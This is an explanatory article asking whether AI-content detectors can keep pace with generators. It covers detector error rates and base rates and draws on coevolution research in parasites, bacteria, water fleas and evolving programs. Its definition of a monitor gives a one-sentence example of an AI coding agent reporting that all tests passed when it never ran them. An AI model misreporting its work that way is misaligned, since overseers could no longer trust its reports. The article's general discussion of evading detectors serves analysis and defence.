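# Can AI detectors keep pace with AI generators? Coevolution theory and the record of synthetic media detection

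## What does keeping pace mean for a detector?

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether an AI system made a given text, image, recording or video. Schools and universities run them on essays, and online platforms run them on uploaded images and videos. The AI systems that produce such material keep changing, so a detector that works well when it comes out may work badly a year later. People often call this an arms race. Some compare it with coevolution in biology, where a parasite and its host evolve in response to each other. Whether the comparison holds depends on which side is changing in response to the other, and on what counts as keeping pace.

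Three kinds of AI system come into it:

- A generator produces synthetic text, images, video or speech. A student who asks a chatbot to write an essay is using one.
- A detector judges whether an item is synthetic or deceptive. The student's teacher pastes the essay into one and a few seconds later reads "98% AI-generated" on the screen.
- A monitor is a detector that watches another AI system's statements, reasoning or actions for deception. A software company that lets an AI agent edit its code might have a second model read the agent's log and raise an alert if the agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them.

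Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, starts from the teacher's case and asks what the 98% measures. It could be the probability that a chatbot wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. To find out how good the detector is, one has to run it on items of known origin and count its mistakes.

### Error rates

A detector usually gives each item a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold. Items that score above the threshold get a flag. Two rates then describe the result:

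- The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags (flagged fakes divided by all fakes).
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags (flagged genuine items divided by all genuine items).

A text detector with a 1% false positive rate labels one in a hundred human-written samples as AI-generated (*AEyeDE*, 2026). Researchers often report the true positive rate at this setting because, in a school or a court, a false accusation is a worse mistake than a missed detection.

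Lowering the threshold catches more fakes and also flags more genuine items. Two other measures describe a detector without anyone having to choose a threshold first:

- AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.
- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where missed fakes and false alarms are equally frequent. Lower is better.

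Eight imaginary photographs can illustrate all of these measures. Suppose four fakes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine photographs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one fake and one genuine photograph, so the AUROC is 81%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one of the four fakes and flags one of the four genuine photographs, so the equal error rate is 25%. To avoid flagging any genuine photographs, the detector needs a threshold above 0.7, at which it catches only two of the four fakes.

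Real detectors with a respectable AUROC can still miss most fakes at a strict threshold. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested their own company BitMind's product on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Their video model reached an AUROC of 82%, slightly above the best commercial detector in the benchmark's original results, but caught 24% of the fake clips at a false positive rate of 1%. Their image model had an AUROC of 92% and caught 58% of fakes at the same false positive rate. Because vendors have an incentive to emphasize AUROC, the less flattering detection rates are probably more trustworthy.

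A false positive rate also depends on whose work the detector is checking. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those were early detectors, but the problem persists. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text gave higher rates on real web pages.

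One good way to check a detector for false alarms is to run it on material from before the generators existed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, and both wrongly flagged very few. Also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false alarm rate about tenfold. The rates were higher for whole applications than for single essays, since every extra essay is another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% rate per essay and five essays, nearly 5% of honest applicants would have at least one flag if errors are independent.

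### When fakes are rare

Neither error rate answers the teacher's question, which is how likely a flagged item is to be fake. That also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items:

- Of the 100 fakes, the detector flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 genuine items, it flags 495.
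- That makes 585 flags, of which 90, or 15%, are right.

In general, if π is the share of fakes among all items, then

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Schnell works a nearly identical case, with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, 16% of the flags are right. If half are, 95% of the flags are right, and it is still the same detector.

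When fakes are rare, cutting false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct far more than catching the last few fakes does. If the detector in the 10,000-item example caught every fake, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares working image detectors. With 1% of images fake, 57% of one detector's flags would be correct, against 13% for an ensemble (several detectors whose scores are combined), because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

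A test set can also make a detector look better than it is. The one in *VendorBench-100* (2026) is 79% fake, so a detector that labels every item "fake" gets 79% right without being able to tell real from fake.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged item. A human reviewer who reads only the 585 flagged items instead of all 10,000 still finds 90 of the 100 fakes. But 15% is far too low to justify accusing a student. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a detector's score may be enough to decide what to review first but far too weak for a public accusation.

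### Three situations that people call an arms race

One is pursuit. Generators improve for reasons that have nothing to do with detectors: customers want realistic pictures, companies build models that make them, and the people who train detectors collect the new output and try to catch up. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniGenDet*, describe image generation roughly this way. In their account the two fields developed largely independently, with generator developers working towards realism under no forensic requirement while detectors learned from fixed or outdated fakes. (Their paper also opens with a "constant arms race" in which each side drives the other's evolution, which is a different claim.)

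Keeping pace can also mean that detectors and the tools used to evade them adapt to each other in use. A detector flags a student's essay, the student turns to a paraphrasing tool, the detector company adds paraphrased text to its training data, and then somebody updates the paraphrasing tool. In *Synthetic Counteradaptation*, Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei (2025) split such sequences into mutation, adaptation and counteradaptation. In their imagined example, photorealistic deepfakes appear, governments require watermarks (hidden signals that mark a file as AI-made), and hackers train networks to erase or forge the watermarks.

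BitMind's detectors come from a real contest of this type, in which participants compete for money. Some supply synthetic media and earn a delayed reward that depends on how often their media fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the whole prize. The pool of test material changes about every four hours. But the organisers designed this market, and a forger outside it may respond to detectors quite differently, or not at all.

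The remaining situation is joint training, where one process changes both the generator and the detector. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each learns from the results.

The biologist Daniel Janzen gave a way to tell these apart in "When is it coevolution?" (*Evolution*, 1980). In his definition, which Yoder (2025) quotes in full in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, a trait in one population first changes in response to a trait in another population. Then comes "an evolutionary response by the second population to the change in the first". This two-way process is called reciprocal adaptation.

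Pursuit includes only the first step. New generators force changes in detectors, but those changes do not alter the next generator. If every detector vanished, the generator companies would probably go on building much the same models. Mutual adaptation and joint training include the return step, so they count as coevolution. UniGenDet barely qualifies, because each side adapts to the other only once. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune one model for both generation and detection, with the detecting part drawing on the generating part's internal features. They then freeze the detector and train the generator to align its features with the detector's.

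Biologists use "arms race" to mean a form of coevolution. The glossary of *Host–Parasite Coevolution in Primates* describes an evolutionary arms race as a struggle between coevolving genes, traits or species that leads to adaptations and counter-adaptations. Pursuit is not an arms race in that sense.

Janzen mostly wanted to rule out weak claims of coevolution. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023), an earlier version of Yoder's essay, lists the two main kinds. One rests on matching traits, but two species may fit together only because each already had the right traits when they met. Similarly, a detector may catch a new generator's pictures because the generator reuses an old component, even though the two have never adapted to each other. The other kind rests on selection that researchers have shown in only one direction, as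 with pursuit. Janzen did not require both sides to change at the same time, so a detector update that arrives six months after the fakes can still be part of coevolution.

Yoder thinks that biologists have relied too heavily on the strict definition of coevolution. Measuring selection on both partners takes so much work that for milkweeds and monarch butterflies, a textbook pair, the two halves of the evidence came 16 years apart. Yoder would rather ask how species evolve together than whether a particular case counts as coevolution. But even this looser approach requires each species to have shaped the other, so it also excludes one-sided pursuit. Theories about parasites and hosts likewise assume that both sides respond. Where nobody on the generator's side is reacting to detectors, those theories are of little use for judging a detector's prospects, and the speed of generator development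 matters more.

### Which side is the parasite

In the biological analogy, the generator is the parasite and the detector is the host, because a fake has to get past the detector much as a parasite has to get past an immune system.

Computer scientists often assign the roles differently, with the solution to a problem as the host and the test as the parasite. This usage goes back to Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, where the hosts were sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many the network failed to sort. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* gives the general scheme, in which a solution is scored by the tests it solves and a test by the solutions that fail it. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, prefer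 the host-parasite analogy to predator and prey for most such programs, because they usually have just two populations, one of which poses problems for the other.

If a company is training a detector, the fakes are the tests and the two conventions agree. If it is training a generator and grades the output with a detector, the detector is the test and is therefore called the parasite. Readers of the computer science papers have to check which side the experimenters were trying to improve.

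### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the least demanding sense, a detector keeps pace if it catches today's fakes at a false positive rate its users can accept. Even this takes more than a good average. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector meant for real use should be judged by its weakest result across the relevant generators, subjects and kinds of file processing. BitMind's image model had an AUROC of 99% over a panel of 21 generators, but 86% on one of them, Hourglass. A forger who uses Hourglass benefits from that weaker result however well the detector does on the other twenty.

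A harder standard is catching fakes from future generators, which nobody could include in the training data. Testing this properly means freezing a detector and later running it on newer fakes. Miyachi and Uys froze their models on April 15, 2026 and ran them on about 16,000 images and 17,000 videos from late June and early July. The models flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. That is a decent result over a short wait, but although the files were new, the generators behind them may not all have been. The collection also held no genuine media, so the test could not measure the false positive rate. Over longer periods, detectors do lose accuracy without updates.

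The most demanding meaning is holding the error rate steady over years at a bearable cost. This meaning allows retraining, so it depends less on any single model than on whether somebody can afford to keep replacing it. Miyachi and Uys also compared their releases on one fixed set of images from recent generators. The November 2025 release had an AUROC of 84% and the April 2026 release had 90%, but the later one had trained on output from those generators. The gain is therefore evidence about the value of retraining, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles unseen fakes.

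The work of keeping pace includes collecting new fakes and checking flagged items. At a 1% false positive rate, a platform with a million genuine uploads a day gets 10,000 false alarms daily. It also has to update its sample of genuine material, because human writing changes as people get used to AI tools. Schnell speaks of "two moving families", and a detector's false positive rate can drift even in a year with no new generator.

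A steady error rate does not guarantee that the detector prevents any harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that a victim may comply before a correct warning arrives, or may ignore it. When a caller impersonated a Ferrari executive, the recipient of the call stopped the fraud by asking a question that relied on shared knowledge.

A detector can also have a steady error rate without winning. Biologists use the term Red Queen dynamics for contests in which both sides keep adapting and their relative standing stays about the same. A detector in such a contest would keep pace for as long as someone kept paying for updates.

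## What do parasites and their hosts show about who gets ahead?

The Red Queen entered biology as an explanation for extinction. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how long groups of related species had lasted in the fossil record, and found that their age made no difference to their chances. If a tenth of the genera in some group die out every million years, a genus that has already lasted 30 million years runs the same one-in-ten risk over the next million as a genus that has just appeared. The number of survivors from an original N₀ then falls exponentially,

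N(t) = N₀ e^(−δt),

where δ is the extinction rate. Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later restated the result: the rate differs from group to group but stays constant within each, as far as the data can show.

This was odd, because natural selection ought to make species better at surviving. Van Valen argued that a species lives mostly among other species, which are adapting too, so each one's gain is a loss for the rest. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Palaeontologists still disagree about how constant the rate of extinction is, and how much of it is due to other species rather than to things like climate.

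Around 1980 biologists began to apply the idea to hosts and parasites, mainly to explain why animals and plants reproduce sexually. Offspring with new combinations of genes are harder targets for parasites that have adapted to the parents. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that each side's average fitness stays the same in this version. A group at the University of Basel found that such contests can run without interruption for many millions of years, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024).

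### Escalation and fluctuating selection

Two quite different processes can keep both sides running.

In escalation, which biologists call arms race dynamics, each side gains new defenses or means of attack while keeping its old ones. A mutation that lets hosts resist more kinds of parasite spreads through the whole host population, and then a mutation that lets parasites overcome that resistance spreads through the whole parasite population. Over time, hosts can resist a wider range of parasites, and parasites can infect a wider range of hosts.

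In fluctuating selection, host and parasite types become more or less common over time, but neither side gets better overall. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* describes the cycle. Parasites do best when they target the most common host type, so a rare host type escapes them and multiplies. The parasites that infect it then multiply too, and reduce its numbers before it can take over the population.

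Under escalation, a detector trained on five years of fakes can still easily catch those from the first year. Under fluctuating selection, a detector gets somewhat worse at catching old kinds of fakes as it adapts to new ones, so a forger can benefit from going back to the old kinds.

Escalation and fluctuation can both occur in the same pair of species, and Brockhurst and colleagues think they often do. Which one dominates depends partly on how infection works. Escalation is likely if some hosts can resist all the parasites that other hosts resist, plus more, while fluctuation is likely if each parasite can infect only the host type it matches.

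### A matching model with two types

The simplest matching model has host types A and B, and two parasites that each infect only one of them. Let h be the share of hosts that are type A and p the share of parasites that infect A. Every host meets one parasite at random, and infection costs a host a fraction s of its offspring. In the next generation the share of type A is

h' = h(1 − sp) / (1 − s[hp + (1 − h)(1 − p)]).

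The top line is the offspring of type A, which meets a matching parasite with probability p. The bottom line is the average for all hosts. If a parasite loses a fraction u of its own offspring when it meets a host it cannot infect, the matching equation is

p' = p(1 − u(1 − h)) / (1 − u[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]).

Suppose that s and u are both 0.5, that 70% of hosts are type A, and that the parasites are evenly split. In the first generation nothing happens to the hosts, because both types run the same risk. But parasites that infect A find a host more often, and their share rises from 50% to 57%. After that the hosts start to move too:

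| Generation | Hosts of type A | Parasites that infect A | Encounters that end in infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| 6 | 43% | 75% | 46% |
| 11 | 20% | 43% | 54% |
| 16 | 53% | 15% | 48% |
| 19 | 82% | 23% | 33% |
| 22 | 90% | 56% | 55% |

The parasites that infect A peak in generation 6, when A is already the rarer host. They lag because their growth depends on which host is in the majority. Their share grows as long as more than half the hosts are type A, even while A declines, and falls only after A drops below half. This puts them about five generations, or a quarter of a full cycle, behind A. *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing* gives the same reason for expecting time-lagged cycles wherever infection requires a specific match.

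Over the 23 generations from 0 to 22, the share of encounters that end in infection averages 49% and never leaves the range from 33% to 62%. Both sides have changed enormously, and neither has got ahead. (The swings do get wider with each cycle, and if this went on one type would come close to dying out. In nature, mutation and migration bring rare types back.)

In detection, a host type corresponds to a detector with a particular blind spot, and the matching parasite corresponds to a trick that exploits it. A trick that beats the product every school has bought is more useful than one that beats a product few people use, so a rare detector has some protection, which it loses as it becomes popular.

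The model also shows what happens when hosts meet parasites from earlier or later generations. In generation 11, 80% of hosts are type B. Parasites from the same generation infect 54% of generation 11's hosts, while those from generation 6 infect 35% and those from generation 16 infect 71%. Biologists call this a time-shift test, and programmers also use it on evolving programs.

In *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, Gandon, Buckling and colleagues worked out what escalation and fluctuating selection should each look like in a time-shift test. Under escalation, parasites from further in the future do better because they have accumulated more improvements. Under fluctuating selection, parasites' success alternately rises and falls as the time shift increases. Both processes produce a rise over short shifts, so researchers need a long series to distinguish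 them.

### What gives one side the lead

Gandon and colleagues replace the generation-by-generation sums with two waves:

h(t) = ½ + A sin(Bt) and p(t) = ½ + A′ sin(Bt − C),

where A and A′ are the sizes of the swings, B sets their speed and C is the parasite's lag. The average infection rate for parasites that come from D generations after their hosts is then

½ + AA′ cos(C − BD).

This is highest when D equals C/B, the lag in generations. So the parasites most dangerous to today's hosts are those from one lag in the future, because they have had time to catch up. When the lag is a quarter of a cycle, as it roughly is in the two-type example, contemporary parasites gain nothing on average. To do better, they need a shorter lag.

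A parasite can get ahead of its host by breeding faster. If it breeds ten times while its host breeds once, it goes through ten rounds of selection for the host's one. A larger supply of new variants, from mutation, recombination or migration from other populations, also helps, as does stronger selection on the parasite. These factors can favour the host instead if the host breeds faster, has more new variants or is under stronger selection.

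A species' mutation rate can itself evolve. Most mutations are harmful, so a species in a constant environment benefits from a low rate. In *Mutating away from your enemies*, M'Gonigle, Shen and Otto (2009) study what happens when the environment is an enemy that keeps changing, in which case a higher rate can be an advantage.

Resistance also has drawbacks, and a host falls behind others when these are too great. Populations that live without parasites tend to lose their resistance over time. A detector's main drawback is its false alarms, and some hosts have the same problem. For example, birds that reject forged eggs sometimes throw out their own.

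Finally, the stakes may be unequal. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in their 1979 paper on arms races. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because it is running for its life, while the fox is running only for its dinner. A fox that loses a race can still reproduce but a rabbit that loses cannot, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits.

In AI detection, it is not obvious which side is the rabbit, the one with more to lose. A gang whose scam calls all get blocked loses its income, while a phone company that lets a few through loses very little, so the gang has more reason to adapt. A company that sells an image generator to advertisers may not be trying to evade detectors at all.

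In the model from *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, conflict lowers the fitness of both populations, even the one with the advantage. A population without an opponent quickly gets close to its best possible form and then mostly stops evolving, while two populations in conflict keep each other away from their best forms and go on accumulating mutations.

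### Bacteria and their viruses

Bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) suit time-shift tests because researchers can freeze samples and thaw them later. Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey ran such a test in 2002 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages. They transferred the populations to fresh growth medium at regular intervals, then tested phages against bacteria from other dates. According to Gandon and colleagues, phages from two transfers earlier (about 14 bacterial generations) infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more. The pattern held over much longer intervals, which suggests escalation.

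But *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) followed the same bacterium and phage for longer and found that the arms race slowed down. This is probably because each extra type that a phage can infect, or that a bacterium can resist, weakens it in some other way, and these drawbacks add up. Fluctuating selection continued throughout and came to matter more. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) also experimented with bacteria and viruses and found that extra nutrients reduce fluctuating selection.

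If detectors are similar, a developer's first year of updates could be misleading. Each release might be more accurate than the last on both old and new fakes, until covering another generator starts to reduce accuracy on the others.

*Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* shows that a phage's genes changed far faster when the bacteria it infected could evolve too than when the bacteria stayed the same. Against bacteria that don't change, a phage soon has little left to gain. When both evolved, the fastest changes were in the genes that the phage uses for infection, and separate populations diverged much more.

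### Water fleas in dated mud

Pond mud can preserve hosts and parasites much as a freezer does. The water flea *Daphnia magna* produces dormant eggs that sink to the bottom, where the mud also preserves spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops infected water fleas from reproducing. For their 2007 study, *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was at most 39 years old. They hatched eggs from each layer and exposed the young animals to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

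Parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the animals on average, compared with 55% for past parasites and 57% for future ones. The same-layer parasites beat the past ones at 10 of 13 depths and the future ones at 11. So within a few years the parasites had adapted to the hosts around them, and a few years later they had lost some of their ability to infect those hosts, whereas escalation would have given the future parasites the highest infection rate.

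The evidence is moderate. The effect was clear (p = 0.01) in the first core, which supplied three parasite samples per layer. The second core supplied only one sample per layer and showed no overall effect of the time shift. An earlier test on *Daphnia* at another site, with a shift of one year, found no sign of coevolution.

Parasites from the near future did best in the two-type example, and Decaestecker and colleagues got the same result from a matching model with four types. But each layer of mud mixes 10 to 20 *Daphnia* generations. When they averaged their simulation over 11 generations, contemporary parasites did best, as they had in the pond. Gandon and colleagues add that averaging alone flattens the curve. The spacing of the samples also matters, and the pattern can appear only if the parasite lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. They conclude that this parasite can evolve faster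 than its host.

Although the parasite could evolve faster, its infection rate showed no trend over the decades. But more recent parasites produced more spores, and the hosts they infected lost more offspring. Similarly, a detector could miss 10% of fakes every year while the harm from those fakes grows, if they are joke pictures in the first year and bank fraud in the fifth.

Other populations also show a lag. Dybdahl and Lively, in *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, followed clones of a New Zealand snail and its parasitic worms for five years and found evidence that rare clones had an advantage and that the parasites responded late. Gandon and colleagues describe a lag within a single patient with chronic hepatitis C. Antibodies from 1990, 13 years after the illness began, could neutralise neither the 1977 virus nor the 1990 virus. A year later, the patient's antibodies worked against the 1990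 virus, but still not against the 1977 one. This delayed and partial response is perhaps the closest biological parallel to an AI detector.

### Hosts that stop resisting

In *Resistance Is Futile*, Walsman, Duffy and colleagues (2023) argue that beyond some point, hosts resist less as parasites become more common, the opposite of what one would expect. Their host is another water flea, *Daphnia dentifera*, which catches a fungus by swallowing spores with its food. Animals that feed faster have more young but also swallow more spores, so resistance means eating less.

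In their model, resistance brings little benefit when parasites are rare. As parasites become more common, the benefit grows and hosts evolve to be more resistant. But once about 46% of hosts are infected, the trend reverses, because a resistant animal is likely to catch the fungus anyway and still gets less food. Hosts then evolve to feed faster, which produces more spores and makes resistance even less worthwhile. Where parasites are abundant enough, a population can settle at either high or low resistance, depending on where it started.

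All this requires that infected hosts can still reproduce. In the model, they have 65% of normal fertility. If infection makes them sterile, resistance keeps rising with the number of parasites.

Walsman and colleagues stocked 50-litre tanks with equal numbers of a more resistant and a less resistant clone. After about ten generations, the less resistant clone made up 17.5% of the animals in tanks with few nutrients and 42.9% in tanks with many, where epidemics were larger. This supports the claim that abundant parasites weaken selection for resistance, but it doesn't show a full reversal, because the less resistant clone fell below its initial 50% even in the nutrient-rich tanks. The experiment was small, with about three tanks per treatment and 85 genotyped animals.

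A university might reason the same way about its detector. If most students use chatbots and the detector misses many of them, running it does little to deter anyone, while every false accusation still does harm. Switching it off could be sensible for the university, but would probably lead to more AI-written essays.

### Digital hosts that outran their parasites

Parasites usually have shorter generations than their hosts, but hosts are not bound to lose. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports this result from Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each host had to perform one of nine logic functions to get the resources it needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect it by performing the same function, and then took 80% of its computing time.

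The parasites died out in 12 of 50 runs, even though they began with a shorter generation time than the hosts (23 time units against 63) and twice as many mutations per copy.

The hosts escaped the parasites by evolving new functions. Parasites evolved into generalists that often performed four or five functions, including some that hosts had already abandoned, so hosts could not escape by returning to an old function. They evolved harder functions instead, although these brought no extra reward. The most complex function evolved in 17 of the 50 runs with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

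The hosts also became more evolvable: a random mutation was more likely to give them a useful new form. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single mutation in the most common host program of each run. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

They then stopped the parasites from evolving in response to the hosts. In one set of runs they replayed the parasite changes from an earlier run, so the parasites kept changing but not in response to the current hosts. Hosts wiped them out in 30 runs, including the original 12. In another set they froze a diverse parasite population from the halfway point, and hosts wiped it out in only 3 of 49 runs. Changing on a fixed schedule was therefore a poor substitute for responding to the hosts, while a diverse but static population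 survived surprisingly well. In both treatments, hosts evolved less complexity than they did under real coevolution.

The slower side can survive by getting better at changing, which is encouraging for detector developers. The nearest equivalent would be a detector built so that its developer can quickly replace the cues it relies on. But while an Avida host can live on any of the nine functions, a detector can only switch to a cue that separates fakes from genuine material, and better generators may leave fewer of those.

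### Where the comparison with detectors breaks down

Engineers can plan ahead, while mutations arise regardless of what a parasite or host will need. A detector company can download a new generator on the day of its release and train on a million of its images before anyone has committed fraud with it. Unlike a parasite, which cannot test an infection in advance, a forger can run a fake through a public detector, see the score and try again before posting anything.

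Engineers can also copy and share their work. A resistance gene needs generations to spread through a population, but a detector update can reach every customer overnight, and a trick for evading detectors can spread as quickly on a forum. Parasites from 20 years ago survive only as spores in the mud, while a forger can still run an image model from 2023 if the weights are saved on a hard drive. A detector therefore has to deal with past and present generators at once, so losing the ability to catch old ones is more dangerous for it than losing resistance to old parasites is for a water flea.

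A model has no fixed generation time. A company may take a year to train a new generator, someone may fine-tune it in an afternoon, and a student can reword a prompt in a minute. The time needed to update a detector varies just as much. In biology, the ratio of generation times strongly affects whether the parasite or the host leads, whereas the lead between generators and detectors depends on how much money and attention each side is willing to commit.

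## When does one side stop learning from the other?

A side can improve only if it can learn what works from its wins and losses, however much money and attention it devotes to the contest. People who evolve computer programs ran into this problem early, and Hillis was among the first to address it.

Hillis wanted a short sorting network for 16 numbers. Each step in such a network, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a network with 65 exchanges and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Others found networks with 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found one with 60.

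Hillis began with 65,536 networks, which shared their first 32 exchanges with the best human designs and were otherwise random. In each generation the computer gave every network some random lists to sort, discarded the worse half and bred from the rest. The best network he got this way had 65 exchanges. One reason he did no better was that after a few generations almost every viable network could sort most of the lists, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

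He therefore let the tests evolve too. Sets of lists that the networks failed to sort had more offspring, and lists that every network could sort died out. If a flawed network became common, lists that exposed the flaw multiplied and the network became rarer. The best network now used 61 exchanges, one more than Green's. Runs without evolving tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands.

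Hillis reports only his best networks and no averages, so luck may have played a part. Pagie and Mitchell offer firmer evidence in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. Their programs had to decide whether a row of 149 zeros and ones contained more ones or more zeros, using a rule by which each cell sees only itself and three neighbours on each side. A high-quality strategy emerged in 2 of the 100 runs that used randomly drawn rows as tests, and in 86 of the 100 runs in which the tests evolved.

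Most of the difference seems to come from a shortcut. Rules easily evolve to treat a long block of ones as a sign that ones are in the majority, which is often true of random rows. The evolving tests came to include rows with a long block of ones but few ones overall, and rules that relied on the shortcut began to fail. A detector that relies on an incidental feature of today's fakes might also improve if its tests evolved in the same way. But Pagie and Mitchell also found signs that the winning strategies could become less general, because they had adapted to the peculiar rows that were exploiting them.

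### How two populations disengage

Evolving tests can also become too hard. When one side wins every contest, the results no longer distinguish better competitors from worse ones, and the two sides have disengaged.

The standard demonstration is the "greater than" game, also known as counting ones. It has two populations, usually of 25 strings each, and every string consists of 100 bits that all start at 0. A string beats another if it contains more ones. Each string plays five random opponents, and strings with higher scores have more offspring. Selection depends only on these scores, not directly on the number of ones.

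Mutation occasionally redraws a bit, which then becomes a 1 with probability β. This bias can differ between the populations, to imitate the many real contests in which one side has the easier job. (Writing a list that is hard to sort is easier than designing a network that can sort it.)

In *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), both populations climb to 100 ones when the bias, β, is 0.5 for each. When β is 0.75 for the parasites and 0.25 for the hosts, they climb together to about 50 ones by generation 150, after which the parasites drift to 75 and the hosts fall to 25.

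To see why, suppose that the hosts have between 45 and 50 ones and the parasites have between 51 and 56. A host with 50 ones is better than a host with 45, but both lose all five of their contests. A parasite with 51 ones wins all five, and so does one with 56. The computer picks parents by drawing a few strings at random and taking the one with the highest score, but now every draw is a tie. Having more ones no longer helps a string to reproduce, and only mutation still changes the populations. If q is the share of ones in a population and m is the chance that mutation redraws a given bit, the expected share in the next generation is

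q' = q + m(β − q).

The share of ones therefore moves towards β, wherever it started. With m = 0.005, hosts that disengage at 50 ones initially lose about 0.125 ones per generation, and parasites gain them at the same rate. Each population covers half of the remaining distance to its bias in roughly 140 generations. Because the two populations are moving apart, chance is unlikely to bring them back into contact.

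The winners can get worse too. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes a run with biases of 0.75 and 0.5 in which both populations came close to 100 ones before they disengaged. The parasites then drifted down towards 75 while winning every contest, so anyone tracking only their win rate would have missed the decline. The second such episode in this run lasted about 250 generations, until the populations happened to re-engage.

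Cartlidge compares this to school exams. In 2003, 38.9% of mathematics students in England and Wales got an A at A-level, and universities found it hard to tell the best of them apart. Similarly, if every product catches 99% of the fakes in a detection benchmark, it is hard to tell which product is best.

Cartlidge and Bullock point out that two populations can disengage even when both are very diverse, if every member of one beats every member of the other. Likewise, a benchmark could contain fakes from fifty generators and still be useless for comparing detectors that catch every one of them.

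A wide range of difficulty helps. Cartlidge also tested hosts with a bias of 0.5 against random opponents that did not evolve and had anywhere from 0 to 100 ones. Most of these opponents were far too easy or far too hard, but a few were usually close enough to the hosts' level to separate better hosts from worse ones. The hosts stayed at around 60 ones, much worse than the 90 or so they could reach against evolving opponents but better than the 50 they drifted to after disengaging.

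### Rewarding parasites for losing sometimes

In evolutionary computation, a parasite's virulence is how strongly the program rewards it for beating all its opponents and not just some of them. Usually every win counts the same, so the parasites that never lose have the most offspring. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed reduced virulence, which gives the highest reward to parasites that lose now and then:

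f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v².

Here f is the reward, x is the parasite's score as a fraction of the best parasite's score in that generation, and v is the virulence setting, between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/v)², so the reward is highest when x equals v and falls off on either side. If the best parasite wins every contest, the rewards are:

| Share of contests won | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
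|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, a parasite that wins more contests always scores higher, as in the ordinary method. At v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters of its contests scores 1, while one that wins all of them scores 0.89, the same as one that wins half. At v = 0.5, a parasite that wins every contest scores 0.

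The useful parasites are the ones that occasionally lose, because some hosts beat them and others don't. Rewarding these parasites keeps them in the population, so the hosts can keep learning.

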